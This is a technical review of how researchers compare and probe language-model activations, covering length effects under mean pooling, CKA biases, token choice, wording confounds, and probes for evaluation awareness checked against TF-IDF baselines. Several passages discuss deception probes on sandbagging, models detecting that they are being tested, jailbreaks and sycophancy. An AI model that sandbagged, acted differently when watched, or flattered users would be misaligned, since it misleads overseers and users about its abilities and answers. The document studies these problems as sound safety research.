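Mitra and Kumar's main experiment concerned a claim that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They took 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and ran the solutions through three CodeLlama models and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. For each problem, they averaged each solution's hidden states across tokens, computed cosines between the averages in the middle half of the layers, and measured how much closer the other languages were to Python than to one another. They tried to predict this "Python proximity" from the ratio of the smallest token count to the largest.

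The length ratio alone explained 72%, 75% and 67% of the variance in the CodeLlama models and 52% in Qwen. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens they had in common raised those figures by at most about one percentage point. In a second experiment, which used Mistral 7B and translated sentences, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine across 442 English–French pairs and 33% across 428 English–German pairs.

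These associations are strong, but the regressions cannot show that averaging caused them. A solution that is much longer in Java than in Python probably also differs in content, for instance by containing more declarations. The length ratio is also an odd predictor, since the formula depends on the two lengths themselves. With r = 41, the expected cosine is 0.25 for prompts of 10 and 20 tokens but 0.77 for prompts of 100 and 200 tokens, although the ratio is the same.

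Even the direction of the relationship depends on which length changes. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation, one prompt always had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and about 333. The formula predicts a cosine of 0.71 when the lengths are equal and 0.79 when they are most unequal. In the programming data, by contrast, Python proximity was higher when the lengths were more equal. The formula can produce that pattern too, if the Python solution is shorter and its length varies.

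However, the formula does not support Mitra and Kumar's explanation that Python's compact code inflates its similarity to other languages. A short text has a noisier average, which lowers its cosine with everything else. If r is 41 and the Python solution has 60 tokens while the others have 100, the expected cosine is 0.65 between Python and Java but 0.71 between Java and Go. Length alone would therefore make Python look like an outlier. Differences in length could explain why Python's proximity to other languages varies from problem to problem, but not why Python would seem central overall.

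Mitra and Kumar got a different result with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. They compared 400 captions of varying length with one fixed image of random noise. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine when they used CLIP's standard method, which reads the caption from its final token, but less than 1% when they averaged the caption's tokens. They attribute the weak effect of length under averaging to low anisotropy and a small r. But low anisotropy means a large r, and the formula predicts a weak effect only if r is far larger than the caption lengths. More usefully for studies of prompts, the test shows that a single final token can also carry information about length.

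### Real tokens are correlated and share a topic

Neighbouring tokens in a text have related hidden states, so their noise is not independent and averaging cancels less of it. Suppose that r is 1 and that the noise at each token has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise at the next, fading geometrically with distance. A 30-token average then removes about as much noise as an average of four independent tokens, and a 100-token average about as much as twelve. The expected cosine rises from 0.80 at 30 tokens to 0.92 at 100, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for independent tokens. Correlation between tokens can therefore make the length effect larger in a strongly anisotropic model.

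A shared topic has the opposite effect. All the tokens in a prompt about tax law have something in common that no amount of averaging will remove. If s is the energy of this topic component relative to the shared vector, two prompts of length n on unrelated topics have an expected cosine of

$$\frac{1}{1 + s + r/n}.$$

As n grows, the cosine approaches 1/(1 + s) instead of 1. With s = 0.1 and r = 1, it is 0.88 at 30 tokens and 0.90 at 100, so length now makes little difference.

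Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the length effect on real text by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which kept the writers and topics constant. They then averaged the last-layer hidden states of DeBERTa, a general-purpose text encoder. The mean cosine between comments rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150.

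These figures also allow a rough test of Mitra and Kumar's formula. With r chosen to match the cosine at 10 words, the formula predicts 0.993 at 150 words, well above the 0.968 that Liu and Shu measured. The cosine rises with length, as the formula predicts, but not by as much. A topic component would cause this kind of shortfall, although longer excerpts also give the encoder more context.

The effect also varied between encoders. With BGE, a model trained specifically to compare texts, the mean cosine rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, another model of that type, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. A researcher therefore has to measure the length effect in the model under study.

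Liu and Shu's work began as a correction to an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservative users of a Reddit forum began to write more alike after late 2022, while liberal users changed much less. The increase in cosine similarity was 0.0081, about an eighth of what cutting the same comments to different lengths can produce. The conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Similarity had fallen as the comments got shorter, and when that decline ended, the statistical model showed a break in the trend.

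Longer texts usually have more varied content, but Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated length from variety in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*. They lengthened each sentence by repeating it up to ten times, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the same collection. On a collection of scientific abstracts, repetition brought the resulting vectors slightly closer together, and adding random sentences had about three times that effect.

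Gao and colleagues also proved how far an average moves from its parts. If k sentence vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine distance of C, their mean cosine distance from their own average is

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C}.$$

For ten sentences, this is 0.05 when C is 0.1 and 0.20 when C is 0.4, so an average of varied sentences represents each of them less well. Matching prompts on token count does not remove this problem. A persona prompt that covers a character's history, values, speech and schedule may still lie closer to the centre of the space than an equally long prompt about one subject.

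### Whether linear CKA avoids the problem

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing the cosine of averages with linear CKA, or centred kernel alignment. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this score for comparing how two networks, or two layers, represent the same examples. Let X and Y be tables with one row per example and one column per coordinate, after subtracting the mean of each column. Then

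$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is high when examples that are similar in one table are also similar in the other. If each table has a single column, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two columns.

Mitra and Kumar treat individual tokens as the examples when they compute CKA. They pair tokens that occur in both texts and compare the two sets of hidden states without averaging, so the formula for averages no longer applies. On the same translated sentences, length explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA. On the programming problems, the standardised coefficient relating length to Python proximity changed sign, from +0.86 with cosine to −0.37 with CKA. They conclude that CKA is immune to length.

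Mitra and Kumar's argument for this rests partly on a mistake about what CKA ignores. They state that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, and that a shift along μ is one. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is unaffected by rotations and by rescaling a whole table, but not by invertible linear transformations in general. A shift along μ adds the same vector to every row, which is not a linear transformation. CKA ignores it only because of the centring step, which Mitra and Kumar leave out when they state the formula.

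Centring can greatly change the CKA value. Suppose three matched tokens have one number each, (−1, 0, 1) in the first text and (0, −1, 1) in the second. Both sets are already centred, their correlation is 0.5, and their CKA is 0.25. If a large shared component adds 100 to every number, CKA is still 0.25 with centring, but the same formula gives 0.9999 without it.

The results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is the same quantity as an older statistic, the RV coefficient. Yet for the same model and problems, Mitra and Kumar report a length coefficient of +0.51 for RV and −0.37 for CKA. The same formula can give different results only if the inputs differ, so the change of sign may come from how they prepared the data.

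Standard CKA is also unreliable when there are few examples and many coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random tables. With N examples and P coordinates in each table, it comes to

$$\frac{P}{P + N + 1}.$$

For 4,096 coordinates, this is 0.997 with ten tokens and 0.976 with 100. Unrelated texts can therefore score close to 1, and the score falls as the number of matched tokens grows, which is a length effect in the opposite direction. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because real hidden states vary along fewer effective directions than random vectors do. Murphy and colleagues found the same bias in brain recordings. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images people had seen, the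 standard CKA between the recordings and image-recognition networks hardly changed. A debiased version, which leaves out each example's similarity to itself, fell to about zero.

For the translated sentences, the average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 or less. Almost every score was at the ceiling, so there was hardly any variation for length to explain. Such scores could come from missing centring, a small number of matched tokens, or one very large first-token vector in both texts. The two smaller CodeLlama models provide better evidence that length does not affect CKA. Their average scores were 0.65 and 0.52, with standard deviations of about 0.2, and length explained less than 0.1% of the variance.

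Token-level CKA would be the wrong tool for most studies of prompt conditions even if prompt length did not affect it. It needs matched tokens, which a persona prompt and an unrelated plain prompt do not have. A researcher could get matched tokens by placing the same question after both prompts. But if the persona prompt shifted the activations of every token in that question by the same vector, centring would remove the shift and CKA would show no difference, even though that shift is often what the researcher wants to find.

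### Which tokens to average

Even when prompts are the same length, the result can depend on which tokens are averaged. An experiment from September 2026 measured this for deception probes. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues had performed worse than chance on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to seem less capable. Their AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 across five models, so they mostly ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. The dialogues were free-form and the sandbagging answers were highly structured, so averaging over the whole response might have made the probes sensitive to format.

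The researcher replaced each of 912 sandbagging-test responses with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer. Two probes, built from the same 287 role-playing examples, differed in which activations they averaged: one used the whole response and the other used its last four tokens. The researcher chose the four-token window on one Llama model, fixed the analysis plan, and then ran the test on Llama 3.2 3B.

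| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. After the researcher corrected an error in how the training dialogues were split, the difference was 0.395. A paper that used only one of these rules could have reported that a fixed format helps the probe or that it hurts, depending on which rule it used.

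The experiment does not show why the changes differ. The fixed sentence changed length, wording and layout all at once, and it removed the reasoning that had led to a response being labeled deceptive. Each pooling rule also had its own probe, so the comparison does not separate the effect of token choice from the effect of fitting a different probe. The interval treats both probes as fixed, so it ignores how much they might change with different training examples. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached 0.946, so the labels were easy to predict without detecting deception. The confirmed result covers one template and one model. In an exploratory test on Gemma 2 9B, the template barely changed AUROC under whole-response pooling.

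Despite such problems, averaging can recover information that no single token holds. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3 14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions. They then used CKA to test whether captions of similar-looking images, as judged by a separate vision model, had similar hidden states. CKA suits this test because the rows are 1,024 matched examples and they used the debiased version. The average of 128 generated tokens scored 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token and 0.35 for taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens.

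The advantage did not extend to the prompt, where averaging the tokens gave a score of 0.18, about the same as using one of the last few tokens. The hidden states of a prompt's early tokens are computed without the text that follows, so averaging mixes them with later ones that are computed from more of the prompt. The case for mean pooling is therefore stronger for studies that average a model's responses, as Lu and colleagues did, than for those that average the prompts, as Vasilenko did.

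Wang and colleagues also always averaged over 128 tokens, so length could not affect their comparison. In a study that averages over whole responses, if a persona makes the model write longer responses, the averages in the persona condition will be less noisy.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, examined what an average leaves out. In the first section's worked example, prompt A3 has tokens (9, 2, 5) and (5, 6, 3), which average to (7, 4, 4). A prompt with two tokens at exactly (7, 4, 4) would have the same average, even though its tokens are not spread out at all. Hara and colleagues defined a score for this kind of loss:

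$$(1 - d_{\mu})\,d_{\Sigma},$$

where the first distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is between the two averages, and the second is between the ways the tokens spread around them. The score is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread tokens.

Hara and colleagues computed this measure for 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. It averaged 0.396 for BERT but 0.018 for GTE, a version of BERT trained further to compare texts. Seven of the eight models with such training scored lower than the models they came from. The main reason was that the tokens within each text had moved close together, so their average described all of them well.

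This is good evidence that averaging works in models whose training rewards useful averages. It provides little evidence about ordinary language models, whose training doesn't reward this and whose tokens may be less concentrated. Hara and colleagues limit their claims to text encoders.

The method of extracting vectors can also change which layer seems most important. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotional people consider them. They took each word's hidden state from the word alone, from a fixed question about its meaning, or from an average over 50 natural sentences. Predictions from isolated words tended to be best in later layers. With surrounding text, performance stayed at 80–90% of its peak across much of the network. The extraction method mattered about as much as the model.

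Some findings held across methods. The last layer was never the best for any combination of model and property, and properties such as word frequency generally peaked earlier than emotional ones. Tikhomirova and Wulff varied a word's context rather than which tokens were averaged, so their results are only indirect evidence about pooling. But they are a reason to doubt any claim that a model represents a persona "in the middle layers" if the claim rests on a single way of extracting vectors.

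### Controls for length and pooling

Matching prompt lengths is the most direct control. Length should be measured in tokens, using the tokenizer of the model under study, because two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. The whole distribution of lengths should also match across conditions. If half the prompts in one condition have 20 tokens and half have 180, their mean length is 100, but their averaged activations contain 2.8 times as much noise energy as those of prompts that all have 100 tokens.

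When exact matching is impossible, a researcher can compare prompts within narrow bands of length and average the results. When Liu and Shu divided the Reddit comments into five such bands, the apparent difference between conservative and liberal users fell from 3.96 standard deviations (p = 0.021) to 1.09 (p = 0.26). This method only works if both conditions have prompts in each band.

Another option is to average the same number of tokens from every prompt. This equalises the noise reduction, but the tokens still come from different positions. The last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt follow 950 earlier tokens, while the last 50 of a 60-token prompt follow only 10. Ending every prompt with the same neutral sentence and averaging only its tokens also keeps the averaged words the same across prompts. It does not equalise the amount of preceding text, so it works best when combined with length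 matching.

Length can also enter the analysis as a covariate, an extra variable in a regression. For prompts that are long relative to r, the formula implies that cosine distance is about

$$\frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

so the sum of the two reciprocal lengths is a better covariate than their ratio or difference. Even a crude adjustment can reveal a problem. When Liu and Shu added average word count to their regression, the estimated difference between the two groups of users fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024. But if all the persona prompts are longer than all the plain ones, no regression can separate length from persona without assuming how the length effect continues beyond the data.

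Liu and Shu also recommend a length-only placebo, which estimates how much of a result length could produce on its own. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month, and repeated the analysis. The placebo reproduced 81% of the original difference. On two technical question-and-answer sites, where answers had grown longer after the release of ChatGPT, it reproduced all of an apparent increase in similarity. A study of prompt conditions can run the same test by drawing replacements from a large pool of unrelated prompts, and it can reuse the pool's hidden states.

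Centring is a less dependable remedy. In Mitra and Kumar's model, subtracting μ would remove the length effect completely. In Liu and Shu's data, it replaced the steady rise with a U-shaped curve, with a mean cosine of 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. It also reversed a real result from a well-known experiment, in which short stories by people given an idea by an AI system were more alike than stories by people who were not. After Liu and Shu centred the vectors and rescaled them to equal length (cosine similarity does this rescaling automatically), the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike. Those stories lay closer to the overall mean, so centring left them with short vectors, and rescaling magnified the noise in them. Measuring each story's squared distance from the average of the others in its condition avoids this problem, and it recovered the original effect.

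No single pooling rule is right for every study, so a paper should report several, such as the average of all tokens, the same average without the first token, the last token alone, and a window of fixed length. The researcher should choose the main rule before seeing the results, and should train and test each probe with the same rule. If two conditions separate under all four rules, the choice of tokens is unlikely to be the cause. If they separate only when the average covers the whole prompt, the researcher should first test whether length or variety of content explains the difference.

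## Do the activations reflect the intended property, or only the words and layout?

Prompts of equal length can still differ in wording, layout, subject and source. For example, the persona prompts might all open with "You are", while the plain prompts come from a collection of customer questions. Such differences can produce a cluster even if the activations don't reflect the persona.

### How far a shared template or topic can move the distances

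The simple model from the previous section gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. As before, r is the ratio of noise energy to shared energy, and the researcher averages over n tokens. Suppose that every prompt in a condition opens with the same k tokens, which therefore have identical hidden states in all of them. If the other condition has a different opening and the same length, the expected cosine distances satisfy

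$$\frac{\text{within-condition distance}}{\text{between-condition distance}} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

A 25-token opening in 100-token prompts therefore makes distances within a condition 25% shorter than distances between conditions.

A shared topic can do more, because it influences nearly every token. If each condition has its own topic, with energy s relative to the common vector, then

$$\frac{\text{between-condition distance}}{\text{within-condition distance}} = 1 + \frac{s\,n}{r}.$$

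With s = 0.1 and r = 1, prompts of 30 tokens are 4 times as far apart when they come from different conditions as when they come from the same one. At 100 tokens, they are 11 times as far apart. Averaging over more tokens reduces the random variation but not the effect of topic, so longer prompts form sharper topic clusters. These figures are rough because real tokens are not independent, but they still matter for a study like Vasilenko's, where all eight identity documents cover the same subject matter.

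### Word form and word meaning

Even a single word can make activations look alike when the meanings differ. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 English nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings and compared sentences containing them in nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They used four kinds of pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
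|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (of a river) |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations inside each layer's perceptron at the last token of the word. Pairs with the same word and meaning scored highest and unrelated pairs lowest. Between them, pairs that shared only a word consistently scored above pairs that shared only a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the gap as a ratio:

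$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{same word and meaning} - \text{neither}}.$$

The ratio R is easier to interpret if we assume that a shared word adds a fixed amount L to the similarity and a shared meaning adds a fixed amount M. Then R equals (L − M)/(L + M), and the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. In Llama 2 13B, R started at 0.911 and reached a minimum of 0.250, so the word's share fell from about 96% to 63%.

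The decline sometimes reversed in later layers. In Llama 2 13B, R rose from 0.262 at layer 10 to 0.476 at layer 20. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, it rose from 0.250 halfway through the network to 0.542 at the end. But R stayed above zero in every layer that Ait Hou and Hwa tested.

Word form has this advantage because a model begins with the same fixed vector for "bank" whatever the word means, and must compute the meaning from context. In the four smaller models with full layer-by-layer counts, fewer than 1% of the perceptron's neurons (its individual coordinates) responded very differently to the two meanings. Cosine similarity over thousands of coordinates gives so few neurons little weight, but a trained probe can find them. In GPT-2, a probe that used only these neurons identified the meaning 91% of the time, compared with 42% for neurons that responded alike to both meanings. Both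 groups carried information about which word was present.

The exact ratios deserve some caution. Two occurrences of "bank" share a word completely, while two synonyms share a meaning only approximately, so the design favours word form. The additive assumption is also doubtful in places. Ait Hou and Hwa call the interaction between word and meaning small because it is below 0.04, but in Llama 2 70B the two middle conditions differ by only 0.041 (0.117 against 0.076). They also measured single words inside the perceptron, while most studies of prompt conditions use hidden states averaged over many words. The ordering still carries over, so an untrained distance measure is likely to reflect shared wording more strongly than shared meaning, especially in early layers.

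Wording can be removed from the activations, but only crudely. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation of its synonyms from the word's own activation, then found the main directions of these differences. Deleting 20 directions closed 37–51% of the gap between the two middle conditions, and deleting 50 reversed the gap. The reversal is not very surprising, since 50 directions can capture most of what 62 vectors contain. In a study of personas, the same operation could delete the persona along with its vocabulary.

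### A design that separates context from layout

Controlling the prompts is usually safer than correcting the activations. Devbunova's March 2026 study, introduced in the first section, used a crossed design that varied the context of a prompt (evaluation or ordinary use) separately from its layout (benchmark question or free conversation). The exam questions came from three benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The conversational test prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.

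The standard probe was trained only on exam questions and unmodified user requests, as in earlier work, while a balanced probe was trained on all four groups. The last two columns show how often each probe predicted "evaluation".

| Prompts | Context | Layout | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
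| User requests | Ordinary use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Length cannot explain the standard probe's errors, because Devbunova sampled user requests so that their length distribution matched that of the exam questions. Before matching, the median length was 248 characters for exam questions and 113 for user requests. Averaging over tokens cannot explain the errors either, because both probes read only the last token of the prompt. The figures above are for layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the standard probe's error rate on rewritten requests stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% from layer 8 to layer 31.

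Two further checks strengthen the case that the standard probe was detecting layout. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests in a formal academic tone but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations, so formality was not the cue. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites initially contained a filled-in answer, and the probe flagged only 55–70% of that batch. After Devbunova removed the answers, which made the rewrites look more like real exam questions, the rate rose to 94–95%.

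### What the balanced probe may have learned

The balanced probe's 7.2% is much harder to interpret. Layout no longer predicts the label in its training data, but the source of the prompts does, because every prompt labelled as ordinary use came from ShareGPT and none labelled as evaluation did.

A little algebra shows why crossing context with layout does not fix this. Let c be the effect of context on the average activation, f the effect of layout, and s the effect of whatever else is peculiar to a group of prompts. A difference-of-means probe trained on exam questions and user requests finds the direction

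$$c + f + (s_{\text{exam}} - s_{\text{user}}).$$

With all four groups in equal numbers, averaging the two comparisons that hold layout constant gives

$$c + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{\text{exam}} - s_{\text{rewritten}}) + (s_{\text{dialogue}} - s_{\text{user}})\right].$$

The layout term is gone, but the source terms remain, and adding more prompts to each group will not remove them. Devbunova used logistic regression, which weights the data differently but leaves the same ambiguity.

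Several features of the data could help a probe rely on where the prompts came from. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-style prompts labelled as ordinary use and none of the others, so its style is a cue. Length is another, because the matching covered only two of the four groups. The rewritten requests were slightly longer than the exam questions, and the dialogue openings were shorter than the user requests, so evaluation prompts tended to be shorter within each layout. Devbunova tested the balanced probe on a random fifth of the same data, where all these cues still worked.

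The perfect score on dialogue openings is also suspicious. A reader who sees only the opening line, without the rest of the dialogue or any question about it, has little reason to think it belongs to a test. This supports the first section's concern that a probe could succeed here by detecting the dataset.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from outside the four groups, taken from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of them as an evaluation. If "evaluation" means that a prompt comes from a benchmark, the balanced probe got all 920 wrong. A model could also fail to recognise these prompts as tests, because a harmful request may look like something a real user would send. These results do not establish Devbunova's conclusion that the balanced probe "successfully learns the underlying concept".

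A better test would keep the source constant or use entirely new sources. A researcher could rewrite exam questions as casual requests, so that both contexts include rewritten and original text, and then test the probe on unseen benchmarks and chat collections. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used a similar design to study the capabilities a request calls for. They classified requests by whether they need outside information, further processing or an action that changes something, which gives eight classes. In one half of their training data, every group of eight requests shares a subject and scenario and contains one request from each class, so the subject cannot predict the class. They also kept five of 25 subject areas out of the training data and added test questions from benchmarks not used in training. They acknowledge that stylistic cues may remain because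 one language model wrote most of the requests.

### Later studies of evaluation awareness

Work published after March 2026 has not settled the question. In June, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reused Devbunova's 5,733 prompts but scored the models' own judgements about whether each prompt was a test. The best AUROC in 32 runs with open models was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 0.508 on these prompts, which is about chance, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. It recognised exam questions as tests over 90% of the time but was almost always wrong about user requests in the same layout.

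The models' answers thus depend on layout, as the standard probe does. They were also less accurate than the balanced probe, which was nearly always right on the same data. The balanced probe may have detected the source of each prompt, which doesn't indicate whether a model is being tested. Alternatively, the models may represent things they fail to report. Choo and colleagues found such a gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe identified all three capability labels for 94% of requests, but the model itself, given four examples, did so for only 68%. Testing on prompts from new sources would help distinguish the two explanations, because a probe that detects the source should fail there.

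Nayan and colleagues favour the view that a real representation exists. On another set of 400 questions, half written to resemble tests and half to resemble real use, rewording the questions cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338. A probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded questions. The probe therefore does not depend on exact phrasing, but it could still be detecting topic or source, because rewording preserves each question's content, including any content that distinguished the two halves.

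They also added a test-versus-use direction at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which changed its behaviour on three tasks, while adding random vectors did not. So the model's output depends on something along that direction, but a direction for layout could affect output too. Across models, Nayan and colleagues found almost no relation between the measures of evaluation awareness. Models that were better at spotting tests among chat transcripts were no better on the crossed prompts (rank correlation −0.18) and had no stronger probe signal (−0.11).

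*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) trains its probe on 16 closely matched pairs of prompts, which avoids drawing the two classes from different datasets. The test set still has this problem, because it compares prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and the two differ in topic, style and length. The paper argues that a direction built from matched pairs is unlikely to track such features. That is reasonable, but 16 pairs only loosely constrain a direction in thousands of dimensions, and a modest accidental overlap with style could raise the score.

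In each of the six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, and random directions did worse. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below chance, so the direction ranked conversations as more test-like than the benchmark. The sign of the effect depended on the layer, which would be strange for a stable representation of being tested. The probe's scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to say that it was being tested. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

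### Text-only baselines

In all these studies, a probe may have found something that anyone could read off the prompt. A text-only baseline predicts the same labels from the text alone, to measure how much of the probe's success this could explain.

Activations are computed from the text, so they cannot contain information about a prompt that the text lacks. In the notation of information theory, with X for the text, H for the hidden states and Y for the label,

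$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X).$$

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts lead to different last-token hidden states, so these states almost surely carry as much information about a property as the prompts do. Researchers can therefore use a probe to test whether the model has made the property easier to read than it is in the prompt's text, rather than whether the activations contain it.

The usual baseline is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It describes a text by how often each word occurs in it, with rare words counting for more. In the simplest version, word w in text x gets the weight

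$$\text{count}(w, x) \times \log\frac{N}{N_w},$$

where N is the number of texts and N_w is the number that contain the word. If all of 100 prompts contain "the", its weight is zero. If five contain "benchmark", each occurrence counts for log 20, or about 3. A simple classifier then learns which words go with which label. Most versions also count two-word phrases, but they ignore longer-range word order.

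*Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (2022) was an early argument for this comparison. Guessing the most common class gives 50% on a balanced dataset, so a probe that reaches 70% looks successful. If TF-IDF reaches 70% as well, the success is a false positive. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the idea into a number that it reports throughout:

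$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{best probe accuracy} - \text{strongest baseline accuracy}.$$

Its strongest baseline can also use the subject area of each question and an annotator's category, so a probe can't outperform it just by recognising the topic. The study first reduces each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 because it has only 784 questions.

One weakness of this measure is that it uses the probe's best layer. Suppose ten layers have the same true accuracy and each estimate has an independent error of about 3 percentage points. The best of the ten will look about 4.6 points better than it is. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces this bias, and choosing the layer on separate data removes it.

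Averaged token embeddings make a slightly different baseline. These are the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. If a text has T tokens and word w has the vector e_w, the average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{w} \text{count}(w, x)\, e_w,$$

so it is just a compressed word count. A probe on this average has the same number of inputs as a probe on a later layer and can use the same classifier, which makes the difference between them a clean measure of what the layers add. Sentence embeddings are much stronger. They come from a separate model trained to compare texts, which takes context into account. A probe that only matches them may still be reading real meaning, but nothing specific to the model under study.

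### How much activations add

Besides the study by Choo and colleagues, three others from 2026 report both kinds of result. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) looks for sycophancy, which here means that a model gives in when a user disputes a correct fact or a balanced opinion. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) classifies short descriptions of events by emotion. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) examines toxic messages, sentiment, content that breaks moderation rules, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The table compares TF-IDF with a probe on the model's activations.

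| Property | Model | Measure | TF-IDF | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.974 | −0.007 |
| Sycophancy about facts | Gemma 3 12B | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| Moderation | Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC | 0.874 | 0.890 | +0.016 |
| Sycophancy about opinions | Gemma 3 12B | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.93 | +0.02 |
| Sycophancy about facts | Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 | +0.03 |
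| Toxicity | Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC | 0.903 | 0.976 | +0.073 |
| Sycophancy about opinions | Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.92 | +0.08 |
| Sentiment | Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC | 0.834 | 0.975 | +0.141 |
| Emotion (ten classes) | Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | 54.6% | 63.6% | +9.0 points |
| Capabilities (eight classes) | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 83.3% | 94.0% | +10.8 points |
| Capabilities, misleading wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 38.6% | 60.5% | +21.8 points |

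Activations add least when the words alone nearly determine the label. Every jailbreak in Lee and Kondor's test set contained at least one of the 50 most indicative words by TF-IDF. In the sycophancy data, one language model had cut each response down to the part that stated the assistant's position, and another had labelled the conversation from its text. Sycophantic responses tend to include a phrase such as "you're right", which a classifier based on word counts can learn. The probe's lead on Gemma could also be due to chance. With about 100 test conversations, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 in a single split, although Baez and colleagues averaged over five splits.

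A direction can still be useful when its probe and the TF-IDF baseline score nearly the same. Baez and colleagues also added the sycophancy directions to Gemma's activations, which changed how often it gave in by 64 to 82 percentage points. A TF-IDF classifier can't be used to change the model's behavior this way. The near-tie shows only that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence for an internal state beyond what can be read from the response. A high baseline also leaves little room for improvement, since a probe can beat a TF-IDF score of 0.97 by at most 0.03.

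Sentiment is the clearest success among the AUROC results. Lee and Kondor attribute the gain to meaning that depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". But their baseline included two-word phrases, so it could count that one, though it would miss sarcasm or a negation several words away.

The emotion study locates the gain more precisely because it includes a token-embedding probe. That probe reached 54.5%, almost exactly the TF-IDF score, as the formula for averaged embeddings would suggest. The nine extra points at layer 11 therefore come from processing inside the network. With 800 test descriptions, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the average hides a good deal of variation between pairs of emotions:

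| Pair | TF-IDF | Probe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% | −1.1 |
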